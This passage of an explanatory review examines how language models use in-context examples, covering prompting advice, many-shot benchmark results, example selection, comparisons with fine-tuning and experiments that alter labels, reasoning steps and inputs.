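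Google's *Include few-shot examples* recommends examples mainly for controlling the format, phrasing and scope of responses, and always together with clear instructions. An older version of the page tells users to experiment with how many to use, since too few may have no effect and too many may cause the model to overfit, or follow the examples too closely.

All three companies see format as a main use for examples, which agrees with the corrected GSM8K scores. OpenAI's advice to begin with no examples fits the mathematics results best. Anthropic's older claim that more examples are better does not fit the AIME results or the collapse in Ministral's performance with three long solutions. Its current advice fits these results better, because a problem with a method and an answer is much shorter than a full reasoning trace and closer to the notes in I2S. Anthropic also tells users to wrap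 examples in tags so that the model can distinguish them from instructions, which is a sensible way to keep it from answering the wrong question.

### No learning from examples, or nothing left to learn

A flat learning curve on GSM8K could mean that newer models no longer learn from examples, or that they already know how to solve school mathematics, so examples don't help. Cheng and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They suggest that modern models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that, like experts, they no longer need the worked examples that help novices.

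The odds formula shows how a model could learn from examples while its accuracy curve stays flat. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1000 to 1 in favour of the right method, and each example multiplies those odds by 10. One example then raises the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, too small a change for a benchmark to detect. The effect of the examples would be easy to see if the odds started at 1000 to 1 against the right method.

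Several results favour this second reading. On the same GSM8K questions, examples helped the weaker models, which had the most left to learn. Recent models also gained on tasks with unfamiliar conventions. On WeeBit, the rank correlation of Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, rose from 0.465 with no examples to 0.769 with three per level when it answered directly. Three long solutions also led Ministral to answer the wrong question, which could not have happened if models ignored examples.

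These results don't establish that models learn a solution form. Assigning reading levels depends on where one draws the boundaries, and the useful mathematics example was a variant of the question. Using invented facts doesn't settle the matter either. Each problem in *LogiNumSynth* stated its own rules, so the examples had no new rule to teach, and it is unsurprising that they didn't help. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a rule that appears only in the examples, like the tripled leftovers.

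## Benchmark results with hundreds or thousands of examples

Until 2023, most language models accepted only a few thousand tokens, and researchers rarely put more than about 32 examples in a prompt. Li, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples*, built small models that could read longer prompts and tested them with up to 2,000 examples. Across ten language tasks, the best scores came at an average prompt length of about 12,000 tokens, six times GPT-3's limit. Prompt limits have since grown much further. A 128,000-token prompt can hold more than 7,000 short customer requests with their labels, or about 220 news articles with summaries, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) accepts two million tokens.

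More examples could help in two ways. First, a larger set is more likely to contain a problem very similar to the new one, whose answer the model can reuse. If one example in every hundred is similar enough, ten random examples include a close match 10% of the time, 100 examples 63% and 300 examples 95%. Second, a larger set can exclude more of the wrong rules that would explain the demonstrations, as in the odds formula. Both effects raise the learning curve, but only the second prepares a model for problems unlike any in the prompt.

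### Close matches or the whole set

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tried to separate these effects. They tested 12 models on 21 tasks with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. For six of the models, they also made two reduced versions of the prompts. One left out the 10% of examples that shared the most words with the new question, and the other left out the 10% that shared the fewest. They then calculated

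sample learning ratio = average of (score without the least similar examples / score without the most similar examples)

over seven prompt lengths. If a model scores 70% without the least similar examples and 56% without the most similar, the ratio is 1.25, which suggests that it depends on close matches. A ratio near 1 means that the closest examples matter no more than the most distant ones.

The ratio was high for tasks with many labels, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types (BANKING77) or requests to an assistant into 150 (CLINC150), and for naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. Zou and colleagues call these similar-sample tasks. The ratio was close to 1 for mathematics, news summaries, hard science questions and most logic puzzles, which they call all-sample tasks.

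Leaving out the closest examples can also remove every example with the right label. To test whether this mattered, the researchers replaced the closest examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Classification tasks still had the highest ratios, but the losses were smaller, so missing labels explain part of the effect.

A model that ignored its examples would also have a ratio of 1, so that ratio does not prove that a model uses them all. Zou and colleagues therefore compared prompts of equal length, one filled with new examples and the other with copies of the examples from the 1,000-token prompt. Llama 3.1 70B did better with new examples on mathematics, summaries and science questions with worked explanations. It did just as well with copies on school science questions, hard science questions with answers but no explanations, and sorting words, so it apparently learned nothing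 from the extra examples on those tasks.

Each score below is an average over several tasks with different measures, so only the changes in score can be compared between the two kinds of task.

| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | similar-sample | 36.4 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | all-sample | 48.0 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
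| Llama 3.1 70B | similar-sample | 38.8 | 66.1 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | all-sample | 53.3 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | similar-sample | 49.2 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large | all-sample | 61.5 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | similar-sample | 31.6 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | all-sample | 40.5 | 42.8 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

Similar-sample scores rose by 30 to 41 points, while none of these four models gained more than about three points on all-sample tasks. Some of the classification gain came from longer prompts showing the models more label names. The prompts contained very little instruction, and 1,000 tokens hold only about 57 CLINC150 examples, so at that length the models could not have seen the names of most of the 150 labels.

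To find out how much close matches contributed, the researchers gave Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B only the closest 10% of examples for each BANKING77 and CLINC150 question. Accuracy was nearly the same as with the full set, especially in long prompts. Leaving out the closest 10% lowered accuracy at every prompt length. At 64,000 tokens, 10% is still roughly 270 to 360 examples, far more than a few-shot prompt contains.

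### Small sets from a larger pool

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, tested whether a few very good examples produce most of the gain from many. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The model wrote the reasoning in the examples, and the researchers kept only solutions that ended in the right answer.

To score the examples, they measured accuracy with random subsets of the pool in the prompt. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy from a list of ones and zeros marking which examples are present. An example's score is the average slope of this prediction for its entry in the list, or roughly how much accuracy should change when the prompt includes it. They ranked the examples by score, built sets of increasing size from the top and the bottom of the ranking, and tested these sets on separate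 questions.

On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 top-ranked examples did almost as well as all 42. On naming shapes from drawing code, about ten top-ranked examples did at least as well as the 30 lowest-ranked. Accuracy on the shape task kept rising as random examples were added, but when the best examples were added first, it peaked early and then fell. These small sets take little compute to use, but ranking the examples to find them requires many test runs on questions with known answers.

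Wan and colleagues' full method, BRIDGE, also uses the selected examples to write new ones:

1. The model solves a set of labelled problems, and the program keeps the correct solutions as a pool.
2. A search program tries 32 subsets of the pool as prompts and uses earlier results to choose the next subset. The search favours accurate subsets and small ones, and it returns the most accurate subset it has tried.
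3. The model solves the labelled problems again with this subset as its demonstrations. The correct new solutions replace the old pool, and the program returns to step 2.

The averages below cover 16 tasks with 75 labelled problems each.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 75 problems, answers only | 74.2% |
| All correct solutions | 79.6% |
| Selected subset of those solutions | 82.1% |
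| New solutions written with the subset as examples | 84.6% |
| New solutions after a second round | 87.1% |

The subset's 2.5-point lead over the full set comes almost entirely from one task, tracking objects that people swap, where accuracy rose from 62.3% to 95.8%. On the other 15 tasks, the subset led by an average of 0.4 points and did worse on seven. For most tasks, selection mainly saved space, but it helped more in generating new examples. When the model rewrote its solutions twice without selection, accuracy was 82.4%, nearly five points lower than after two rounds with selection. Since the pool of problems stayed the same, much of that difference must come from the quality of the written reasoning.

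*Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on GeoQuery, a test of translating questions about US geography into a formal query language. The model scored 21.4% with 10 unselected examples, 35.7% with 20 and 63.2% with 100. It scored 78.2% with only four examples, chosen separately for each question by a retriever that Long and colleagues had trained to pick useful combinations.

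Training the retriever accounts for little of this lead. An untrained retriever also chose four examples per question, using the language model BERT to measure similarity. GPT-3.5 scored 77.5% with these examples, answering only two fewer of the 280 questions correctly than with the trained retriever. Choosing examples by word overlap gave 72.1%, while four random examples gave 11.4%.

Many GeoQuery questions follow the same few patterns, such as asking for the highest point in a state, so a close match can supply nearly the whole answer. Long and colleagues also split the data so that no example in the pool shared a program pattern with a test question. With the trained retriever, scores on three such splits ranged from 34% to 60%. The 78.2% score therefore shows that the model can adapt a close match, but it is weak evidence that four examples teach the query language.

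Retrieval may also have looked better in early studies than it would now. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) attributes part of its early advantage to short context windows, which limited how many random examples fit in a prompt. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on prompts with random examples gain little from a related example, while models fine-tuned on similar examples make better use of one but do worse when no close match exists.

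### Curves that peak and fall

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, put up to 1,300 solved mathematics problems in the prompts of 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with million-token context windows. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, although it fell less for the larger model. The researchers ran each experiment 20 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. They suggest that so many examples exceed the model's capacity for attention or interfere with generalisation, but they did not test either explanation.

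In *AdapShot* (2026), Ou, Guo and colleagues tested several small models with up to 1,024 examples. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compares 8 examples with 250 or 400 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows some of the declines in these studies and in Long and colleagues' test.

| Model | Task | Score at smaller k | Score at larger k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 76% (k = 256) | 73% (k = 512) |
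| Qwen2.5-7B | Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 78.0% (k = 256) | 66.7% (k = 1,024) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (MathQA) | 48.3% (k = 256) | 23.2% (k = 512) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mathematics (MATH500) | 86.3% (k = 8) | 82.3% (k = 400) |
| GPT-3.5 | Geography queries (GeoQuery) | 63.2% (k = 100) | 62.5% (k = 150) |

The declines on GeoQuery and OpenBookQA could be due to chance. The GeoQuery decline amounts to two questions out of 280, and the standard OpenBookQA test has 500 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly four points. The declines on QNLI and MathQA are too large to be due to chance.

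Even a large change in score may be weak evidence of a change in reasoning. When the number of examples rose from 256 to 512, Qwen2.5-7B's MathQA score halved, but its score on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, tripled from 14.6% to 45.6%. The same model reached 79% on SVAMP with Ou and colleagues' own method, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. The scoring counted only exact matches, and the added examples may have changed how the model wrote its answers. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, longer prompts led to more format errors in one set of tests.

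Ou and colleagues' method chooses how many examples to use for each question. It ranks the examples by relevance, adds them in batches and asks the model after each batch whether it is confident enough to answer. It stops when the model is nearly certain of its yes-or-no reply. By their description, even a firm "no" would stop it. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method beat every fixed number of examples on all seven tasks. However, the ranking could explain much of the gain, because the comparison does not separate its effect from that of varying the number of examples.

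In other studies, the turning point came much earlier. Gemini models' performance on algebraic tasks levelled off at about ten examples and mostly declined beyond 50, according to *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025). In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tested up to 512 examples, GPT-5's performance on invented arithmetic levelled off at around 32. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B was the best model on MNLI with four examples and the worst with 128, however the researchers chose the examples. The other models did not show this reversal, and performance on open-ended tasks tended to keep improving up to 128 examples.

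### Examples that a model labels itself

Thousands of labelled examples are often unavailable, so in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produce their own. Each model received 16 correctly labelled examples, then labelled a large pool of further inputs and gave its confidence in each label. The researchers kept the examples with the highest-confidence labels and put up to 2,000 of them in the prompt for classification, or up to 200 for translation.

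Scores typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 examples for classification and 100 to 200 for translation, then declined. With the best number of examples for each task, the method beat the 16 original examples by an average of about 10% across 16 datasets, though choosing the best size for each task makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Without filtering by confidence, the method did worse than the 16 examples in 20 of 32 combinations of model and dataset.

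Gu and colleagues then tested prompts in which every label was correct. Accuracy kept rising past the prompt sizes at which it had peaked with self-generated labels, so they attribute the decline to accumulated label errors, not prompt length. This is a good control because correcting the labels barely changes a prompt's length. The classification and translation tests had only 200 questions each, though, so the exact position of any peak is uncertain.

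### Cost and accuracy compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can use the same labelled examples without putting them in every prompt. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) compares the two on a task of sorting questions into 50 types. With the same 90,000 tokens of labelled examples, many-shot prompting reached 88% accuracy and fine-tuning 83%. Fine-tuning on the whole training set reached 89%.

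However, the prompt can require far more computation than fine-tuning. The questions in this task average about 11 tokens, so 90,000 tokens of examples are roughly 8,000 times as long as a question. If the model reprocessed the examples for every question, answering 1,000 questions would mean processing 90 million tokens of examples. Ten fine-tuning passes over the same examples would process 900,000 tokens. Even if training takes three times as much computation per token, fine-tuning would take less computation in total after about 30 questions.

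Storing the model's processed version of the examples avoids most of this repeated work. The many-shot method in the comparison does this, but the stored data takes up much more space than the small set of extra weights that fine-tuning produces for one task. Those weights also add up over hundreds of tasks, and a prompt needs no training. Memory can also run out entirely, as it did in five of Ou and colleagues' seven tests of Qwen2.5-7B with 1,024 examples.

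The accuracy comparison came out differently in mathematics, where Hu and colleagues found that three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000 problems. Fine-tuning on more problems raised accuracy further, while adding examples to the prompt lowered it. The model probably knew the methods already and needed the examples for little more than the expected form of a solution.

### Length, redundancy, training or size

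If performance falls as examples are added, the curve alone does not show why, because each example also lengthens the prompt and may repeat earlier information or contain an error. Separating these causes requires changing one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of prompt length by repeating one good example, which eventually lowered accuracy. In Gu and colleagues' tests, however, GPT-4o could handle correctly labelled prompts at lengths where prompts it had labelled itself had already begun to fail.

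Llama 3.1 70B's errors at 128,000 tokens also look like an effect of length. Zou and colleagues found that its solutions to mathematics problems got stuck in repetitive loops. The model also gave the number of ways to choose two items from nine as 42, after correctly answering 36 with shorter prompts. A model does not need examples to work this out, so the long prompt had disrupted an ability it already had. Performance also tended to decline at shorter prompt lengths on harder problems than on easy ones.

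Redundancy explains a plateau better than a fall in scores. An example that excludes no further wrong rules leaves the odds of the right rule unchanged, so a fall must have another cause. Zou and colleagues compared new examples with copies at equal length, which shows whether the new ones add anything. Their main curves are less clear because the researchers filled the longest prompts with duplicates when a dataset ran out, so some of the flat stretches may reflect a shortage of new examples.

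Comparisons of model size give conflicting results. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 handled long prompts better than the 7-billion-parameter version. But Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, scored 16.7 on all-sample tasks at 128,000 tokens, while Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion, scored 25.8. Zou and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of training on long texts. For example, the long texts in one stage of Llama 3.1's training averaged about 38,000 tokens.

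*MachineLearningLM* (2025) tests the effect of training more directly by keeping model size fixed. It further trains Qwen-2.5-7B on artificial tasks that involve reading many rows of a table and predicting a missing value. This raised the model's accuracy on real tables by about 15 points on average. With 128 to 1,024 examples, the trained model beat GPT-5-mini by about 12 points and o3-mini by about 16. On tables, at least, a small model's difficulty with many examples came largely from its training.

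Separating the effects of length and redundancy within one model would take two sets of prompts with checked labels. The first would keep the length fixed and vary the number of different examples, using copies to fill the space. The second would keep the examples fixed and add unrelated text. If accuracy fell only in the second set, length would be the cause. If it also fell in the first set as new examples replaced copies, the examples would be interfering with each other.

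## Experiments that alter the examples

Changing one thing at a time can also show what a model takes from its demonstrations. Researchers alter a single property, such as whether the labels are right, keep the rest of the prompt as it was, and compare the scores. If the score falls, the model was using that property. The size of the fall is easiest to read against the gain that the intact demonstrations produced:

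retained gain = (score with altered examples − score with none) / (score with intact examples − score with none).

If a model scores 40% with no examples, 60% with intact ones and 55% with altered ones, the altered examples retain 75% of the gain. A negative value means that the altered examples were worse than none. The measure is useful only when intact examples improve the score. Strong recent models gain little from examples on school mathematics, so garbling the examples reveals little.

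### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced each label with a random one from those the task allows, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

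They then altered other properties on nine of the datasets. They ran each model both as a direct model, which picks the most probable label given the input, and as a channel model, which picks the label that makes the input most probable.

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the task's own set | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower for direct models, at most 2 for channel models |
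| Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to the score with no demonstrations, or below it |

The demonstrations helped the models by showing what the inputs look like, which labels exist and how the two are laid out together, but it mattered little which label went with which input. Scores barely rose beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were correct or random. Min and colleagues suggest that a few examples are enough to convey the format and the label names, and that more examples mainly help a model learn which label goes with which input.

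They conclude that these models did not learn new tasks, if learning means picking up the link between input and label. Under a broader definition that includes adapting to the format and the kinds of input and label, the models did learn.

Averages over many datasets hide some larger effects. On one financial news dataset, the model GPT-J scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels. Random labels are also a mild test, because about half of them are right in a two-class task. In the odds formula, each right label favours the ordinary meaning of the task as much as each wrong label counts against it, so the two cancel on average. Even a model that used every label would therefore often answer as it would have without the examples.

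The choice of demonstrations also matters. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) used examples that resembled the new question and found that random labels lowered performance markedly on almost all datasets. This could mean that models learn from labels when the examples are relevant, or equally that they copy the label of the closest example, which is wrong half the time when labels are random.

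### Flipped and meaningless labels

Reversing every label is a harsher test because the examples then consistently contradict the usual meaning of the task. Google researchers tried this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using six two-class tasks with 16 demonstrations per class. They graded the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%.

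OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. Suppose it followed the flipped labels on a share f of the questions and ignored them on the rest. Then

0.225 = f × 0.097 + (1 − f) × 0.903,

which gives f = 84%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell to guessing level but not below it. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, reduced the effect. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while the tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never dropped below guessing. Flipped labels also usually produced significantly lower scores with the open LLaMA and Falcon models in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023).

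The Google researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so a model had to work out from the examples what each label meant. Large models lost little from this change, and small ones lost much more. Adding demonstrations also helped the large models more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near guessing level with 8 or 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM here, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Instruction tuning helped models learn new labels but made them less likely to abandon the usual meaning of familiar ones.

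In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues used random labels to measure task recognition and arbitrary symbols to measure task learning. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets, with 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations.

With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of the number of examples in the prompt or the size of the model. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. When symbols replaced the labels, small models did poorly with any number of examples, but the largest models improved steadily as the number grew. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the true labels. The largest LLaMA model also improved but stayed behind. Accuracy with symbols rose more steeply for judging sentiment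 than for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The flat curve for random labels may not measure recognition alone. A large model that learns from pairings would also learn from wrong ones, which should lower its score as k rises. The curve could therefore be flat because better recognition offsets the harm from wrong labels.

The symbols also require little learning. A model that can already tell praise from criticism only has to work out which symbol stands for which. Two classes allow two assignments, or one bit, and six classes allow 6! = 720, or about 9.5 bits. The model must also find out that the labels track sentiment and not, say, length, but it can choose among distinctions it already knows. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may map the symbols back to concepts from training, which would make this an advanced form of task recognition.

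### Reasoning steps that do not follow

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the working in the usual chain-of-thought examples by hand so that it no longer justified the answer. One problem asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35. The invalid one finds that one sister has 10 more than the other, adds 35, subtracts a 6 that appears nowhere in the problem, and still ends with the correct answer, 39.

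The experiments tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining facts. One further version of the worked examples put the steps in the wrong order, and another replaced them with steps about a different problem.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K accuracy | Bamboogle F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 45.2 |
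| Invalid steps, right answer | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Steps about a different problem | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that prompts with invalid reasoning steps kept 80 to 90% of the performance of prompts with valid steps, based on total scores. Invalid steps kept less of the improvement over answer-only prompting, 73% on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle, so about a quarter of the benefit depended on valid reasoning. The nine-point gap on GSM8K is a net difference. Of the 196 problems that only one of the two prompts solved, the prompt with valid steps solved 134 and the prompt with invalid steps solved 62.

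The model did not imitate the bad logic in the examples. When its final answer was right, its steps were almost always sound. But after examples whose working concerned a different problem, 15 of the 20 solutions that the researchers inspected strayed from the question, often to stock subjects such as cats and dogs. Relevance and order apparently mattered more than validity because the model could already do sound arithmetic, but needed the prompt to show that it should write out steps about the question.

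### Does this mean that models learn nothing?

In the chocolate experiment, the prompt contained no valid reasoning but the model's solutions did, so the model must have already learned from training how to solve such problems. The experiment did not test what the model would do with examples of a method it did not know. Therefore, even if wrong examples work almost as well as right ones, models may still learn something from examples.

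Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own results. None of their changes significantly affected Flan-PaLM, whose training included step-by-step solutions to both kinds of question. They suggest testing learning on tasks where models have less prior knowledge. The invalid examples can also be seen as defining an unusual task, writing bad reasoning, which the model failed to learn.

If each flipped label counted 10 to 1 against the ordinary task, 16 of them would outweigh prior odds of a million billion to one. A small model that ignored them must therefore either give each label far less weight or assign the reversed task almost no prior probability. If evidence grows only with the square root of the number of examples, as some fitted curves suggest, 16 labels count as four, and prior odds of 100,000 to 1 would outweigh them. Larger models followed the flipped labels in the same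 test, so the result from small models does not apply to language models in general.

A fall in the score also does not reliably show learning, because wrong labels hurt a model that copies the nearest label as well as one that has learned the mapping from its examples. Meaningless labels separate learning from recognition better, since a model cannot use prior knowledge to work out what "foo" means, but they do not rule out copying either.

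### Correct examples that do harm

The experiments above put errors into the demonstrations. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the inputs but kept every demonstration correct. In their sentiment test, they edited a sentence to reverse its meaning and updated its label to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became a negative example when they changed "can" to "can't".

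Each prompt contained 32 examples, with a reminder of the task after each one. The questions were unaltered sentences. The researchers ran every test 100 times, each time choosing at random which examples to replace. As a control, they replaced the sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No examples | 32 intact | 24 of 32 altered | All altered | All neutral facts |
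|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

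Llama-3.1-8B lost 33 points when all its examples were altered, compared with about four with neutral facts, so losing track of the task cannot explain most of the harm. (The paper's text describes the fall as starting from 98.2%, which is the score with no examples.) A few intact examples reduced the harm considerably, and the same model still scored 90.9% with eight of them. The largest recent models were almost unaffected. However, the test is small, probably 110 sentences, since the scores without examples are all multiples of 1/110. Most models also had almost no room to improve.

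Qiu and colleagues explain the harm by separating whether an example is correct from whether it is useful. They define the usefulness of example i as

usefulness(i) = error rate without example i − error rate with it,

which depends on the questions. A prompt full of altered examples shifts the model's estimate of what kind of input to expect and how to decide. The same example could therefore do harm on ordinary sentences and help on altered ones.

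One test asked models about altered sentences. Qwen2.5-32B scored 79.1% with no examples, 37.3% with 32 intact examples and 99.2% with 32 altered ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, scoring 93.6%, 62.6% and 85.6% in the same three conditions. The intact examples, though correct, sharply lowered both models' scores. Two of the smallest models broke the pattern, as altered examples lowered Gemma-4 2B's score from 46.1% to 28.8% and Qwen3.5-2B's from 39.2% to 15.8%.

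Surface copying would produce much of this. An altered sentence shares nearly all its words with an ordinary one but has the opposite label, so a model that copied the label of the most similarly worded example would mislabel either sentence when shown the other. In a further test, Qiu and colleagues made the altered examples less similar in form to the originals, and the harm was milder when only some of the examples were altered, which fits the copying explanation. They describe their account as an abstraction, not a full description of the mechanism.

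The position of the altered examples affected different models' scores differently. When Qiu and colleagues altered 24 of the 32 examples, Llama-2-7B scored 88.2% when the altered examples were in random places and 77.5% when they came last, next to the question. Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first, scoring 83.4%, compared with 94.9% when they were in random places.

### Distracting facts in logic and mathematics problems

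For logical reasoning, Qiu and colleagues left the answers and the worked solutions alone. They added irrelevant facts to the problems in the demonstrations and shuffled the premises. The prompts had eight examples. These are the results for the hardest problems, in percent:

| Model | No examples | Intact | All altered | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 | −23% |
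| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 77% |
| Gemma-4 4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 98% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 | No gain to retain |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 | No gain to retain |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 90% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more stable, and they express losses as percentages of the score with intact examples. Measured in points, however, the two Llama models lost almost the same amount, 5.9 and 5.3. The larger one had gained much more from its examples, so it kept most of the benefit, while the smaller one fell below its score with no examples. The newer Gemma and Qwen3.5 models lost less than two points at either size.

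The effect of model size is clearer on problems of medium difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.8 points and the 70-billion-parameter version lost 1.2, while the small Gemma-4 lost 4.3 and the large one lost 0.7. On the easiest problems, the altered examples made no consistent difference.

In mathematics, the researchers added irrelevant numbers to 16 worked examples and tested only the 2023 Llama-2 models. On complex problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger models' scores did not fall. On simple problems, the largest model lost 6.4 points and the middle-sized one lost none, so larger models were not consistently less affected by the irrelevant numbers.

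These distractions alter the examples only mildly, since each solution still shows which facts to use. Most models kept well over half of their gain. This suggests that they rely mainly on the layout and the worked solution, which the distractions did not change.

### Examples that a model writes for itself

Altering the examples can also test the effect of their relevance, since human learners need relevant examples to transfer a solution. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced analogical prompting, which asks the model to recall three to five problems relevant to the new one, solve them, and then solve the new one, all in a single response. The prompt contains no solved examples. Given a question about pilots who receive meals at random, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote problems about drawing coloured balls from a bag, then used the same method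 to answer the question.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, the technique scored 77.8% on GSM8K, against 76.7% for five worked examples from the training data and 75.8% for an instruction to think step by step. On MATH the scores were 37.3%, 34.9% and 33.9%, in the same order. The lead over worked examples on GSM8K amounts to about 15 questions if all 1,319 were used.

Results depended on the strength of the model. With text-davinci-003, accuracy was 61% when the model wrote its own examples and 57% when it was given five similar examples retrieved from the training data. With the weaker text-davinci-001, accuracy was 9% with self-written examples and 11% with retrieved ones. On GSM8K, accuracy was 76.1% with one self-written example, 77.5% with three and 77.8% with five.

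For competitive programming, the researchers also asked the model to write a short tutorial on the main concepts before its examples. This raised GPT-3.5's share of solved problems from 13% to 15% and GPT-4's from 17% to 19%. Without the tutorial, the models tended to recall problems that resembled the new one in wording but not in method.

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, asked whether relevance was the cause. They changed a few words of the prompt so that GPT-3.5-turbo would write other kinds of examples, including random mathematics problems and biology questions such as how photosynthesis works. Each GSM8K and MATH score is an average over three samples of 500 questions.

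| Examples the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the question | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| "Not applicable" to the question | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random, same type of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, different type | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant examples gave the worst results in mathematics and the best on the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks. Qin and colleagues traced the mathematics result to errors in the examples, which the model had written itself. They checked 50 MATH examples of each kind by hand and found that 62% of the relevant ones were correct, compared with 86% of the random ones, because problems that resemble a hard question tend to be hard too.

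To test this, they moved the self-written examples into the input, where they could edit the answers.

| Answers in the examples | GSM8K, relevant | GSM8K, random | MATH, relevant | MATH, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 70.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| The model's own | 71.2 | 72.0 | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4's, mostly correct | 75.2 | 75.6 | 44.4 | 40.0 |

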